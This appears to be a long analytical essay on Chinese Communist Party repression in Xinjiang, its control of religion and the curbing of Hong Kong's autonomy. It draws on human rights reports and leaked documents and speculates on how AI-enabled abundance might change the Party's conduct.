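Xinjiang covers a sixth of China, borders eight countries, and is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The Party faced violence there and responded by detaining roughly a million people. It has reported no attacks since early 2017, so its conduct since then tests the hope that a secure Party would leave people alone.

### From bombings to camps

Riots in Ürümqi, the regional capital, killed 197 people in July 2009, most of them Han Chinese, according to the official count. In March 2014 a group with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, far from Xinjiang. Two months later attackers drove into a street market in Ürümqi, threw explosives and killed 39. The government blamed Uyghur separatists, and a jihadist group abroad, the Turkistan Islamic Party, claimed some of the attacks. It is hard to say how much foreign groups had to do with the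 violence. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) points out that the government tightly controls information about it.

Xi's government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in May 2014. In August 2016 the Party transferred Chen Quanguo, its secretary in Tibet, to the same post in Xinjiang, and the campaign became far harsher. From 2017 police sent people to "political education" camps without charge or trial. Human Rights Watch's *China* (August 2026), a review of the decade, gives an estimate of one million Uyghurs in the camps.

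### How the platform chose suspects

Much of the selection ran through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police database built by a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used to communicate with the database, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

The process starts with collecting data. When officials visit homes or stop people in the street, they record each person's height, blood type, car, religious practice and contacts abroad. Cameras recognise faces, petrol stations make drivers swipe an identity card, and some checkpoints secretly log the identifying numbers of every phone that passes through. The system also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries, and files all this under each person's national identity number.

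It then applies rules, and most of those Human Rights Watch found were simple. It calls for an investigation when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, when someone's phone drops off the network, when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, or when someone leaves their registered area without permission. The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who have returned from abroad, have more children than the law allows, have given up their smartphones, or seldom use their front door. Officers also had to look for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. They could visit someone just because a relative had got a new phone number.

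The officer receives a "mission" on his phone with a name, an address and a description of the problem. He questions the person or the family, sometimes searches their phones, picks a reason from a menu, and reports whether the police should look further. He can mark a family as suspicious, for example, if they have a high electricity bill and no explanation for it, such as a new appliance. When a flagged person reaches a checkpoint, the app shows officers whether to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them at once.

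A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in a police detention centre. About a week after his release, an alarm went off as he walked into a shopping mall. The police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated their list every day. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer said that would be better.

Human Rights Watch studied a copy of the app from November 2017, without a password or a connection to the police servers. Its analysis therefore shows what the app told officers to do, but not how often they did it or what the central computers calculated. Leaked documents fill part of this gap. In a police bulletin published in 2019 as part of the China Cables, officials reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that they had sent 15,683 of them to camps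 and arrested another 706. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) uses a separate leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees to show how the programme selected people.

Even a much better system would have struggled to find terrorists this way, because there were so few. If 1,000 of the 13 million were planning violence, and the system caught all of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everybody else, it would still flag about 130 innocent people for each guilty one. But catching terrorists may not have been the main purpose. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one page of the app.

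### The labour of watching

All this took an enormous number of people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor households. From 2016, under the "Becoming Family" campaign, officials also stayed in Muslim homes, and by the end of 2017 more than a million were taking part. Chen introduced "convenience police stations", which he had used in Tibet, and built about 7,500 of them on street corners. According to Coda Story, a former policeman told an unofficial tribunal in London that he was one of up to 150,000 recruits sent to the region. The regional government's spending on domestic security almost doubled in 2017 to about 58 billion yuan, or roughly 2,400 yuan per resident.

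Officials complained that the platform's demands left their colleagues with red, tired eyes, and Human Rights Watch wondered how long the authorities could keep it up. Some officials also had doubts. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, built large camps as ordered but then quietly released more than 7,000 people, partly because he feared that so many detentions would hurt the local economy. The Party jailed him and had officials across Xinjiang listen to his confession. In 2017, it also investigated more than 12,000 of its members in the region for failings in the fight against separatism.

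Wang's disobedience did not stop the campaign, just as General Xu's refusal in 1989 did not stop the crackdown, but an AI system would not have released those 7,000 people.

Capable AI could replace most of the home visits and the menus, and it might also reduce the number of prisoners. In 2017 the police knew little about most of the people they detained. A government that could read every message and predict most people's behaviour might lock up only a few thousand people and restrict where the others could go, as the authorities did with Alim. That would be much better for the people who would otherwise be in prison, but nobody would be any freer to disagree.

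### How many people

The first estimates of a million detainees were based on little evidence. For one of them, a human rights group interviewed eight Uyghurs in 2018 about their home villages and extrapolated from their answers to the whole region. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who has done more than anyone to find and publicise official documents on the camps, estimated one to two million detainees in his testimony to the US Congress (Zenz (2023)).

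Better evidence came in 2022 from the Xinjiang Police Files, a collection of hacked documents and photographs that an anonymous source had passed to Zenz. According to the files, more than 12 per cent of adults in one county, Konasheher, were in a camp, prison or other place of detention in 2017 and 2018. The same rate among Xinjiang's roughly nine million Turkic Muslim adults would mean about 1.1 million detainees. Konasheher is in the heavily Uyghur south, where the campaign was harshest, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

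Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on leaks. Journalists at BuzzFeed News noticed that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had blanked out parts of its online maps at the sites of known camps. They checked other blanked-out places against satellite images from other providers and found more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. Such images show walls and watchtowers but not how many people are inside.

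Witnesses add detail, though most of them left years ago. One exception is Zhang Yabo, a Han Chinese who served in the Xinjiang police from 2014 to 2023. *Escaped Policeman from China Provides an Inside Look at the Police State* (Giesen, Obermaier and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he fled to Germany in August 2025 while on a coach tour. He estimates that camps held about a quarter of the adults in his village between 2017 and 2019, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Witness Testimony Provides Further Evidence of the Ongoing Uyghur Genocide*. This is a single witness's estimate for one village, and it reached the public through groups that campaign against the Party.

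The most authoritative assessment is from the UN human rights office, which interviewed 40 people and examined Chinese laws, statistics and leaked documents. It concluded in August 2022 that the detentions "may constitute" crimes against humanity. The office did not try to establish how many people were in the camps, and 40 interviews would not have been enough to do so. Its conclusion matters mainly because it came from an office that depends on member states and had delayed publication for months under heavy pressure from Beijing.

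### After the camps

In December 2019 the regional government announced that everyone in the centres had "graduated". This was partly true. The Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) finds many signs that the authorities had largely wound down the camps by then, and the database has documented more than 1,000 releases.

But the courts had also been giving people formal sentences since 2017. The database estimates around half a million prison terms, based on court statistics, the size of the known prisons and local imprisonment rates, which all give roughly that figure. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) reports more than 578,000 prosecutions in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2022. Some were for ordinary crimes, but at the national rate a region with Xinjiang's population would have had only about 180,000 prosecutions, which leaves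 around 400,000 unexplained.

The average sentence is close to ten years. In 2019 a court gave Helchem Pazil, an elderly woman, 17 years for religious gatherings with friends and family six years earlier. The authorities reportedly released her in 2023 when her health failed, but the database has recorded 177 deaths among people serving such terms. Zhang thought that more than half of the camp detainees in his area had gone on to prison, according to The Tribune's *World Uyghur Congress urges global action*.

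The closing of the camps is therefore weak evidence that the Party relaxed once it felt safe. Life did become easier for many people outside prison. After Ma Xingrui replaced Chen in December 2021, the police became less conspicuous, and the authorities now let some Uyghurs living abroad make supervised visits. But the Party has announced no amnesty, though it could release elderly women at hardly any risk. Courts also continue to sentence people. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a December release, reports that a well-known Kazakh writer, Zhengis Reskhan, was sentenced to seven and a half years. Many of the people arrested in 2017 should finish their terms around 2027, and how the Party treats them will be better evidence than anything it has done so far.

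The state also moves villagers into factory and farm jobs. According to Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025), a research centre at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimated that 3 million Uyghurs were subjected to forced labour in 2023. The regional government announced about that many labour transfers that year, so the estimate depends on counting nearly all of them as forced. Some of these workers surely wanted the wages. But the app's 36 suspicious types included people who, for no apparent reason, were unwilling to enjoy "policies that benefit the people", so a villager who knew this could not safely turn down a job.

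The detentions also broke up families. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate, again from the victims' database, that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018. Some went to state orphanages, and many others now attend boarding schools that teach in Mandarin. One article in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* (2026), a digest of recent research, traces how the state closed or merged village schools and moved the children into central ones.

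### Births and the word "genocide"

Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while China's overall birth rate fell by only about a sixth. The UN office noted that in 2018 doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations for every 100,000 people, compared with about 32 in China as a whole. In a leaked list from Karakax county, the most common reason for sending someone to a camp was having too many children.

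Beijing attributes the fall in births to later marriage, better education, and enforcing the same birth limits on everyone. Xinjiang had long allowed minorities one more child than Han couples. In 2017 it set the same limits for both, two children in towns and three in the countryside, and began to enforce them strictly. This change explains part of the fall, as does the detention of so many husbands and wives. Applying the same limits to everyone hardly excuses the government, which was then urging Han couples elsewhere to have a second child.

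The US government has called all this genocide since January 2021. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, preventing births within a group or forcibly transferring its children to another group can count as genocide, but only if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group, in whole or in part. *Persecution of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* (Vu, 2026) lists state-imposed birth control among the reported abuses. In December 2021, the London tribunal, which had no legal powers, found no mass killing but ruled that China had committed genocide, based on the birth measures alone.

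Some people who accept nearly all the facts doubt that they amount to genocide. They argue that the Party wants Uyghurs to be obedient and Chinese, which is different from wanting there to be no Uyghurs. The Chinese government also cites the growth of Xinjiang's Uyghur population from about 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020, though most of that growth came before the birth rate collapsed. The UN human rights office did not use the word "genocide". The evidence for crimes against humanity is much stronger, since that charge doesn't require proof that anyone meant to destroy the group.

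The dispute matters less for a forecast than for a court. If the Party got exactly what it says it wants, millions of people would still be registered as Uyghurs, but they would speak Mandarin at home and have little in common with their great-grandparents.

### Beijing's defence

The government first denied that the camps existed. From October 2018 it called them vocational training centres and said they taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremists. It says its policies ended a wave of terrorism, and that no government would have stood by while people were murdered in markets and railway stations. In a March 2019 white paper, it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It also points to new roads and hospitals, rising incomes and the end of extreme poverty in the region. Many Muslim-majority countries have supported Beijing at the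 UN, although some of them depend on Chinese loans and trade.

The end of the attacks benefits both Uyghurs and Han, and the campaign probably contributed to it. But even by the government's own count, the camps held more than 75 people for every terrorist arrested, and the government defined terrorism very broadly. The Police Files also include instructions to shoot people who tried to escape, which is hard to reconcile with the government's description of the camps as training colleges.

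The danger also does not explain why the repression went so far. Attacks in 2013 and 2014 killed a few hundred people in a region of more than 20 million. Zenz thinks the leaders were gripped by "political paranoia" and came to see a whole population as a threat. If so, the hopeful forecast may be wrong even if the Party represses people only when it feels threatened, because even a small danger can make it feel that way.

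### One nation by law

The Party recently wrote part of its approach into national law. The legislature passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026 by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, as JURIST's *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights* (2026) reports. The law took effect on 1 July.

*Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (Wei 2026) compares the law's final text with two earlier drafts. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching in every school, a rule the first draft lacked. Article 15 also commits the state to having children learn Mandarin before they start school. Parents must teach their children to love the Communist Party and must not teach them ideas that harm ethnic unity. Local governments must use housing and employment policy to mix ethnic groups, and online platforms must delete and report posts that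 damage unity. The government also wants people to use AI to bring the groups closer together.

Some of the law is more liberal. It bans discrimination against any ethnic group, protects people who want to marry outside their own, promises to respect the learning and use of minority languages, and keeps the system of regional autonomy. *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the law as a basis for cohesion and common prosperity among 56 ethnic groups. The law's effects depend largely on which articles officials take seriously, and officials who want promotion will probably pay more attention to promoting unity than to protecting minority languages.

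The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) compares the new law with the autonomy law of 1984. In the 1984 law, written soon after the Cultural Revolution, the Party provided for teaching in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism. The new law contains no such warning and builds on what scholars call "second-generation ethnic policies", which aim at a single national identity instead of making room for several.

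Tibet had many of these policies first. The Tibet Action Institute, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that at least 800,000 Tibetan children aged 6 to 18 lived in state boarding schools, about three-quarters of Tibetan pupils. Three UN experts put the number at around a million in 2023. The government replies that Tibetan villages are small and far apart, and that parents choose these schools freely. Distance is a fair explanation for some of the boarding, which is common in rural China. But just over a fifth of pupils board nationwide, and parents have little choice once officials have closed the village school. International Campaign for Tibet's *New PRC Ethnic Unity and Progress Law Enforces Assimilation of Tibetans* (2026) argues that the Party used Tibet as a testing ground for the policy behind the law.

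Inner Mongolia is even more revealing, because it had no terrorism and hardly any separatists. In 2020 the authorities there replaced Mongolian with Mandarin as the language of instruction in several subjects. Parents protested and kept their children at home, and the Party then purged ethnic Mongolian officials whom it thought half-hearted. Fear of violence can't explain that policy, so the leaders seem to want a single national identity even where nobody is threatening them.

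### What abundance would change

The economic motives for using Uyghur labour would disappear first, because robots could do the work. But the labour transfers were never only about production. Machines already pick most of Xinjiang's cotton, and the government has kept expanding the transfers. In 2014 speeches that leaked in 2019, Xi worried that unemployed people in Xinjiang would cause trouble, and he liked factory jobs partly because they mixed ethnic groups. A government with that worry would look for another way to keep people occupied and supervised after the jobs had gone.

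Xi also said in those speeches that Xinjiang had been growing fast and living standards had been rising, yet separatism and terrorism had increased all the same. He concluded that development does not bring lasting security by itself. This is probably the most important evidence in the whole case for a forecast about abundance, since Xi was speaking in private to officials about what prosperity could and couldn't do. (He also warned them against trying to wipe out Islam and against discriminating between ethnic groups, so he was not simply urging them on.)

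The Party's desire to control territory might weaken in one of the three possible worlds, the one where it rules everywhere. Xinjiang's frontier would then have no military value, and robots could mine the desert whatever language local people spoke, so the Party would have little practical reason to care whether Uyghurs felt Chinese. If China were only the strongest of several powers, it would still want secure control of Xinjiang for its oil, gas, coal, abundant sunshine and long frontier.

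The doctrine of one nation would survive abundance most easily, because it was never a response to scarcity. At present, officials can truthfully defend teaching Uyghurs in Mandarin by saying that those who speak it get better jobs. That argument would no longer hold in an economy with good machine translation and few jobs. If schools kept teaching in Mandarin anyway, the aim would plainly be to instil a shared national identity, and this would show how much the Party cares about the doctrine.

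The Party was much more tolerant of minority languages in the 1980s than in the 1960s, and a successor to Xi might return to the approach of 1984, but the change could come too late for many Uyghur families. A Uyghur girl who entered a Mandarin kindergarten at the age of three in 2017 is now twelve, and may have children of her own around 2045. If she speaks Mandarin to them, they will probably not grow up fluent in Uyghur. A more tolerant government in 2060 could give them the right to use the language, but they might not be able to speak it. Canada took Indigenous children from their families for more than a century, and by the time it apologised in 2008, most of their languages had few young speakers left.

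AI could help the Uyghur language survive a little, by preserving recordings and teaching it. It could also speed up the language's loss, if every child had a patient and entertaining tutor that spoke Mandarin and taught the official history. More than ten million people in China are registered as Manchus, members of the group that ruled the country until 1912, and hardly any of them speak Manchu. Most of that change happened before the Party took power, and much of it happened without force. The Party is not in conflict with the Manchus, and it could treat the Uyghurs the same way once they no longer had a distinct language and culture to defend.

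## Control of religion

The Party's treatment of Han Chinese Protestants in Beijing is better evidence than its treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang of how it would treat rival moral authorities once it had little else to fear. These Protestants belong to the same ethnic group as the country's leaders and threaten nobody, whereas the Party's dispute with Islam in Xinjiang was mixed up with ethnicity, territory and terrorism.

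### Waiting for religion to fade

The Party set out its basic position on religion in Document 19, which the Central Committee circulated in March 1982. Red Sails' *On the Question of Religion* reprints an English translation. The Party traced religion to people's fear of nature and, later, to their misery under oppressors, who used religion to control them. It expected religion to disappear by itself, but only in the long run, once China had achieved material abundance, good education and a high level of "Socialist democracy". Until then, citizens could choose whether to believe, though Party members had to be atheists.

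The leaders had a practical reason for patience. The Party had tried to stamp out religion during the Cultural Revolution, and they admitted in Document 19 that this had driven believers underground, where religion made some headway. They now called coercion in matters of belief "fruitless and extremely harmful".

So far the theory that abundance makes religion fade has done badly in China. The Party counted 3 million Protestants in 1982 and 38 million in 2018, after income per head had grown more than tenfold. The earlier count probably missed many people who had learned to hide their faith, and several rich countries in Europe and East Asia have become much less religious, so the theory may still turn out to be right. But the Party set no date by which religion should have faded, so if it doesn't fade, officials can keep waiting or decide that somebody is keeping it alive. They already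 warned in Document 19 of underground churches set up by hostile foreigners.

Since 2015, Xi has promoted Sinicization, the policy of making religions conform to socialism and to a Chinese culture defined by the Party. According to the official report of a September 2025 meeting, translated in CSIS's *At the 22nd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, he called for religions to adapt their doctrines, management, rituals, customs and rules of behaviour, guided by the core socialist values, an official list of twelve.

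Jiang Zemin was already urging religions to adapt to socialist society in 1993, long before Xi took power. But under Document 19, the Party mainly wanted clergy to be patriotic and obey the law, and it promised not to interfere in normal worship. It now also wants clergy to revise what they teach. In 2018 the official Protestant bodies adopted a five-year plan for Sinicization that covered theology, hymns, clergy dress and church architecture.

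### Permission to worship

The state recognises five religions, which AsiaNews' *Xi Jinping's diktat to religions* lists as Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Protestantism and Catholicism. Each has one or more "patriotic" associations, whose basic task, according to Document 19, is to help the Party and government carry out religious policy. In the 1980s, according to *Supervision of Christianity in the People's Republic of China*, patriotic clergy supervised believers and answered to the state's Religious Affairs Bureau and to the United Front Work Department, the Party body that manages relations with influential groups outside the Party. In 2018 the department took over the state's religious affairs agency, so the Party now does this work directly.

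Protestants in China who want to start a church need a registered building and a pastor approved by the official Protestant bodies. Under rules from 2021, the pastor must support the Party's leadership. Pastors may not preach in the street or take money from a foreign mission, and in many places they cannot run a Sunday school. To put sermons online, they need a registered organisation with a special licence. In September 2025 the government added a code of online conduct that restricts clergy to preaching on these licensed platforms and forbids them to use the internet to teach religion to minors or raise money for religion.

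Many Protestants avoid all this by meeting in homes or rented offices, in groups called house churches. In Document 19 the Party disallowed such meetings in principle but told officials not to enforce the ban too rigidly. For about thirty years many officials followed that advice, and some house churches grew to more than a thousand members.

### Falun Gong and Zion Church

Falun Gong had no church buildings and was not at first in conflict with the government. Its founder, Li Hongzhi, began teaching slow exercises and a moral code in 1992, and for several years he belonged to the state association for such exercises. By the late 1990s some officials estimated that he had 70 million followers, though the government later said 2 million. On 25 April 1999, after police arrested practitioners in nearby Tianjin, about 10,000 people stood quietly outside the leaders' compound in Beijing to ask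 for official recognition.

Jiang wrote to his colleagues that night, alarmed that the movement had gathered so many people without the security services noticing. He asked whether Marxism could really fail to defeat what Falun Gong taught. Many practitioners were also Party members, which made his worry about its teachings more serious.

The government banned Falun Gong that July. Police sent practitioners to labour camps without trial, beat them and deprived them of sleep to make them renounce their beliefs in writing. Falun Gong groups say they have documented more than 5,000 deaths, most of which outsiders can't check. An unofficial tribunal in London concluded in 2019 that the state had killed Falun Gong prisoners for their organs, which Beijing denies. China closed the labour camps in 2013, but courts still jail practitioners under a law against cults. The movement now runs newspapers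 abroad that call for the Party's downfall, which it began to do only after the ban. The Party cites this opposition, which it helped to create, to justify the repression.

The Party treats house churches much less harshly, though it has become less tolerant of them. Ezra Jin founded Beijing Zion Church in 2007. According to ChinaAid's *China lifts bail restrictions on 4 Zion Church members; 8 remain detained* (2026), the authorities closed its main congregation in 2018 after it refused to install surveillance cameras. ChinaAid is a Christian group that campaigns for house churches, but news agencies and other human rights groups report the same main events. After the closure, Zion moved to small meetings and online services, which made it harder to watch and helped it grow to about 5,000 regular worshippers in dozens of cities by 2025.

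Human Rights Watch reported that police arrested nearly 30 Zion Church pastors and members in seven cities in October 2025, a few weeks after the new online code. Reuters' *China detains dozens of underground church pastors in crackdown* called it the biggest crackdown on Christians since 2018. Police at first accused them of illegal online religious activity, according to Human Rights in China's *CCP Launches Nationwide Crackdown on Zion Church*. Prosecutors later turned to accusations of fraud and illegal business, arguing that the church's offerings were fraud and its religious training was an unlicensed trade. In 1982, the Party had seen no need to interfere with small, voluntary donations.

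Prosecutors have also brought fraud charges outside Zion. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Court Holds One-Day Fraud Trial for 70-Year-Old Pastor Over Church Donations* (2026) describes the November trial of Gao Quanfu, of a different church called Light of Zion, which ended without a verdict. Such charges let the government say that it is punishing a swindler and leaving religion alone. But a judge can check them against evidence, and in October 2026 prosecutors asked for more time to investigate the Zion case because they lacked evidence. In November the authorities lifted bail restrictions on four members, while eight others stayed in detention.

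CNA's *Pastor freed from prison in China* (2026) reports that the authorities released Jin in July, weeks after Donald Trump asked for his release, and that he joined his family in the United States. Like Wei Jingsheng in 1997, he got out because Beijing wanted something from Washington, but his less famous colleagues were not released.

### Who chooses the bishops and the lamas

In Document 19, the Party called the Vatican imperialistic and told Chinese Catholics to run their church without it. But in September 2018 Beijing signed an agreement that gives the pope a part in choosing Chinese bishops. Aleteia's *China, Holy See extend bishops agreement for 4 more years* (2024) reports that the agreement was renewed twice for two years and then for four, until October 2028. The text is secret, but as far as outsiders know, the Chinese side proposes a candidate and the pope can refuse him.

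Both sides gained something from the agreement. Every bishop in China's official church is now in communion with Rome, for the first time since the 1950s. The agreement has also filled some empty posts. *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy* (Shi, 2026) describes the ordination of a 42-year-old bishop for a diocese in Inner Mongolia. But about a third of the dioceses were still vacant when the two sides renewed the deal in 2024, according to *Rome and Beijing renew agreement on episcopal appointment for another four years* (AsiaNews, 2024).

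Beijing has also shown that it has more power than the Vatican over the appointment of bishops. In April 2023 it moved a bishop to Shanghai without the pope's consent, and Pope Francis approved the move three months later. The Catholic Herald's *China deal under scrutiny as Leo approves bishop for vacant diocese* reports that in 2026 Pope Leo accepted another candidate selected by the state church, despite questions about the man's part in persecuting Catholics. The Vatican's foreign minister, Archbishop Gallagher, says in The Catholic Herald's *Vatican foreign minister* (2026) that the deal is evidently flawed but better than nothing. He may well be right, since without a deal the Church would have had no say over either appointment.

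The Party claims even more authority over Tibetan Buddhism. Tibetans believe that certain great teachers, or lamas, are reborn as children, whom other lamas then find and test. Since 2007 a monastery has needed permission from government officials, who must be atheists, to recognise such a child. The more important the lama, the higher the level of government that must approve, up to the State Council, and nobody outside China may take part.

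The Party's leaders are preparing for the death of the Dalai Lama, who fled to India in 1959 and remains the most revered figure in Tibetan Buddhism. On 2 July 2025, four days before he turned 90, he announced that he would have a successor and that only his own office could recognise the child. The Chinese government replied the same day that the choice required its approval and a lottery using a golden urn, a method introduced by a Chinese emperor in the 1790s. There will therefore probably be two rival Dalai Lamas.

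Tibetan Buddhism already has two claimants to its second-highest position, the Panchen Lama. In May 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima. The Chinese authorities took him away within days, then installed another boy of the same age. The government says the first boy is now a graduate with a job and wants to live in peace, but no independent visitor has been able to ask him.

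### Mosques that had permission

The Hui are mostly Chinese-speaking Muslims. They number about 11 million and live all over the country. They have no separatist movement and no leader abroad. Their mosques are largely registered and their imams licensed. Even so, since about 2018 officials have replaced the domes and minarets of a great many Hui mosques with Chinese-style roofs, and have closed or merged mosques in some villages. In August 2018 thousands of Hui occupied the square outside the Grand Mosque at Weizhou, in Ningxia, to stop its demolition. The government backed down for a while, then replaced the domes. In 2024 workers removed the dome from the mosque at Shadian, in Yunnan, one of the last large Arab-style mosques.

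Officials say they are reversing "Arabisation", and many of the domes were built in the last few decades, when Hui communities could afford to copy buildings they had seen in the Gulf. But domes do not help people organise protests. From 2014, officials in Zhejiang province similarly removed the crosses from more than a thousand churches, many of them registered. When Gu Yuese, the pastor of the largest official church in the provincial capital, objected, police detained him.

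### How many believers

The Chinese government counted nearly 200 million religious believers in 2018. In a large Chinese survey the same year, only about one adult in ten, or roughly 110 million people, named a religion. But in another survey, a third of adults said they believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva (a being who helps others towards enlightenment). Many people burn incense and pray for a good exam result without thinking of themselves as belonging to a religion.

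Christians are the hardest to count. The survey in which people named their religion suggests about 20 million adults, the government's figure is 44 million including Catholics, and some Christian groups claim 100 million. People may hide their religion from an interviewer, while churches have reason to exaggerate their numbers. Surveys show no growth in the Christian share since about 2010. Nobody yet knows whether this is because fewer people are converting or because more are hiding their religion.

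The growth in places of worship since the late 1960s supports a milder view of the Party's record. The Party had closed almost all of them by then. *Religious Policy in China* records that by 1984 some 1,600 Protestant churches had reopened, along with about 14,000 mosques in Xinjiang alone. The country had about 30,000 places of worship in 1982 and 144,000 registered ones in 2018. As a young county secretary in Hebei in the 1980s, Xi helped monks restore a famous Buddhist temple.

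In *Study Religious Policies and Perform Religious Work Effectively*, Zhu Weiqun argues that the reform era has proved the Party's policies correct. Zhu was judging his own work, as a senior official of the United Front Work Department, but most believers do worship without trouble. A retired woman who attends a registered church in Nanjing may notice little of the Party except a flag in the courtyard and some patriotic phrases in the sermon. Even at Zion, most ordinary members were not jailed.

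### What the Party objects to

The Party objects to independent organisation more than to belief. It treats Zion's pastors and the woman in Nanjing differently, though they read the same Bible and hold much the same creed. They differ mainly in whether the Party approves their leaders and can watch their meetings. The objection to independent organisation also explains why the Party tolerated Falun Gong's teachings for seven years but banned the movement within three months of the gathering in Beijing.

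Foreign ties make the Party more hostile to a religion, partly because treaties after the Opium Wars forced China to admit missionaries. But these ties don't seem decisive, and the Party will accept them if it can control religious appointments. It has made a deal with the Vatican, the most centralised foreign religious authority, and it suppressed Falun Gong, which began in China, far more brutally than it ever treated Catholics after Mao.

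The removal of domes and crosses doesn't fit either explanation, because those congregations were already under official control. The removals and an instruction to rewrite doctrine both suggest that under Xi the Party also cares what believers value, at least when they display it in public. The Party can tolerate people who pray for health or hope for a good rebirth, but it is much less tolerant of those who think that God, or a lama, could tell them the Party was wrong. Wang Yi, a house-church pastor in Chengdu, preached that and criticised Xi by name, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for inciting subversion.

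### Religion under a rich and secure Party

If the Party's main objection to religious groups is that they organise independently, AI could make it either more tolerant or less. A government that could listen to every sermon would not have to close a church to learn what happened inside, so it might leave harmless churches alone. But it would also discover thousands of small groups that survive now because nobody has noticed them or the local police don't bother to act. The trend so far suggests that the Party would become less tolerant, since it could monitor citizens far better in 2025 than in 2005 and it tolerated less. Wealth might also remove a reason for tolerance, because officials have welcomed churches and temples that run nursing homes, and robots could do that work.

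If the Party restricts religion because of its foreign ties, it could loosen those restrictions once it ruled the whole world, because no hostile power would be left to send missionaries. The pope would also have no bargaining power, and the Party would probably want a say in choosing the next one, since it already insists on choosing the next Dalai Lama.

The most worrying case would be if the Party objected to belief itself. In 1982 the Party argued against coercion largely on the grounds that it didn't work. AI tutors and companions might make it work by steering children away from their parents' religion, without arrests. A patient Marxist would see no need for this, because abundance should cause religion to fade on its own. But people who had plenty and no work might turn to religion for a purpose, and officials would then have to admit that the theory was wrong or find someone to blame.

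Nine of the twelve men who founded the London committee of the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. They worshipped outside the state church, raised their own money and wrote constantly to fellow Quakers in America. Under the Party's present rules, they could have been arrested for all of that. Independent religion does not guarantee moral progress, since other Christians defended slavery from the pulpit and Tibetan monasteries, as the Party often points out, held serfs until the 1950s. But a government that licenses every preacher selects them for loyalty, whether or not their moral ideas are good.

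## Hong Kong

The Party governs few people who are both rich and used to speaking freely, and most of them live in Hong Kong. The city has 7.5 million people, good universities and an income per head about four times the mainland's. Before taking it over from Britain in 1997, China promised in writing to leave the city's way of life unchanged for fifty years. Hong Kong is therefore the best available test of how the Party treats people who have plenty, and of how far people it does not yet rule can trust its promises.

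### The promises

Britain held most of Hong Kong's land on a lease that ran out in 1997. In the Joint Declaration, a treaty the two governments signed in December 1984 and registered at the United Nations, Britain agreed to hand over all of Hong Kong and China set out how it would govern the city. Beijing would handle defence and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its capitalist economy, currency, courts and responsibility for public order, and its people would keep their freedoms, including freedom of speech, the press, assembly and travel. The Hong Kong government still lists among the terms a promise that these policies "will remain unchanged for 50 years", until 2047.

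In 1990 China's legislature wrote the promises into the Basic Law, the city's constitution. It went further on democracy than the treaty, which had said only that Beijing would appoint the chief executive (the head of the city's government) after local "elections or consultations". The Basic Law made universal suffrage the ultimate aim for choosing both the chief executive and the city's legislature, but set no date.

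The danger to Hong Kong's autonomy was visible in the documents that promised it. Beijing kept the final power to interpret the Basic Law, and the Sino-British Joint Declaration named no court that could hear a complaint from Britain.

### From the streets to the National Security Law

The Basic Law also required Hong Kong to pass its own law against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. When the government tried in 2003, about half a million people marched, a pro-business party withdrew its support, and the government shelved the bill. In 2012 the government also dropped a plan to make "national education" compulsory, after protests that 15-year-old Joshua Wong helped to lead, and Beijing tolerated both retreats.

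In August 2014 Beijing ruled that voters could elect the next chief executive, but only from two or three candidates approved by a committee that Beijing's supporters dominated. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days in the Umbrella Movement, and police arrested nearly 1,000 people. Opposition legislators voted the plan down the next year, so the city got no popular election for chief executive.

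The largest protests began in June 2019 against a bill that would have let Hong Kong send suspects to mainland courts. Organisers said two million people marched on 16 June, while the police put the peak at 338,000, or about one resident in 22. The government suspended the bill and later withdrew it, but by then the protesters also wanted universal suffrage and an inquiry into the police. Some threw petrol bombs and wrecked railway stations. One set fire to a man who had argued with them, and a 70-year-old cleaner died after a brick hit him. Police fired about 16,000 rounds of tear gas and shot three protesters with live bullets. They arrested 10,279 people in all, according to Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong arrests 291 for endangering national security in past 4 years*. In November 2019, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils on a record turnout.

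Beijing answered with the National Security Law, which the standing committee of its legislature passed on 30 June 2020. Human Rights in China criticizes the haste, the secrecy and the complete lack of public consultation, and residents first saw the full text when it came into force. Under the Basic Law, Hong Kong was to pass such a law "on its own". *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), a legal note, explains that Beijing instead consulted the city's government and then added the law to an annex of the Basic Law that lists the national laws in force in Hong Kong.

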